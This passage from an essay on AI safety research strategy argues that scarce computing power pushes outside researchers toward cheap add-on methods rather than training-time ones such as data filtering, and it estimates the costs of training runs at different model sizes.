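He still sees value in techniques that are easy to implement, but he is now less enthusiastic about relying on a few employees to implement them and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. This also affects which methods are worth developing, since a method that companies adopt reluctantly needs to work even when the people implementing it don't care much whether it does.

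### How limited computing shapes the choice of methods

All four strategies depend on which methods researchers have invented and tested, and outside researchers can test add-ons much more easily. Suppose they test 50 add-ons and five training-time methods, and labs adopt 10% of each. On average, labs would adopt ten times as many add-ons despite having no preference between the two, and someone counting adopted methods could wrongly conclude that labs prefer add-ons.

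Nobody seems to have counted safety methods this way across the field, but plenty of evidence shows that limited computing power restricts what outsiders can study. In early 2026, Kyle O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic had wanted to study how the effects of data filtering change with model size, but lacked the computing power. He hoped they could do it later in the year. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs. They also chose to train several weak models instead of fewer capable ones, which is partly why they tested behaviour with multiple-choice questions.

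Small pretraining runs are surprisingly cheap, however. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) used 255 models, each trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. If an H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the largest of these runs takes

10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

or about 69 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $140. Even if all 255 models had been that large, training them would have cost about $35,000, which many university groups could afford. The study found that risks related to a model's capabilities and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not, so small models can answer some questions about safety.

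At about $40,000 a run, training Tice and colleagues' four main versions three times each would cost $480,000. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing to train. One run at 70 billion weights would then cost about $4 million, and training both a filtered and an unfiltered model for comparison would cost about $8 million.

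Filtering research needs experiments of about that size. Rathi and Radford warn that the improvement they saw in larger models could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a few in its prompt. They leave models above 7 billion weights to future work.

Staffing is also an obstacle. In the same funding application, Geodesic said that its bottleneck was staff and that it had about $500,000 worth of computing from the UK AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026, enough for about twelve runs like Tice and colleagues'. It described itself as the only organisation outside the leading labs able to study pretraining safety openly and at scale. It was making that claim to donors, and EleutherAI might disagree, but there are clearly very few such organisations.

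Geodesic complains that Anthropic did not describe its work on teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour in enough detail for others to replicate it. Because of this secrecy, an outside team can use a lot of computing power on a training method and still test it in a pipeline quite unlike a lab's.

Large open-weight models allow a compromise between pretraining a model from scratch and lightly fine-tuning an existing one. Geodesic now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights that it considers roughly as capable as OpenAI's o4-mini, and adds its own midtraining and fine-tuning. This avoids the cost of pretraining, but O'Brien warns that it still takes much more effort and computing than light fine-tuning, and that researchers wait much longer for results. Researchers also can't use this approach to learn how different pretraining would have changed the model.

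The shortage of computing power probably also biases researchers' sense of what is promising. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on how researchers choose problems, describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends months on a very hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob picks an easier problem, produces small but tangible results, and stays. Over time, the field comes to consist mostly of people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. Students face similar pressure when they can finish a steering experiment in a month but would wait a year for the computing power to test a new architecture.

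If so, low adoption is a poor reason to fund fewer training-time methods, because researchers have barely tested many of them. Funders could pay for matched pairs of models at several sizes for many teams to study. A large lab could afford this more easily, since the $8 million pair would have been about 0.16% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.
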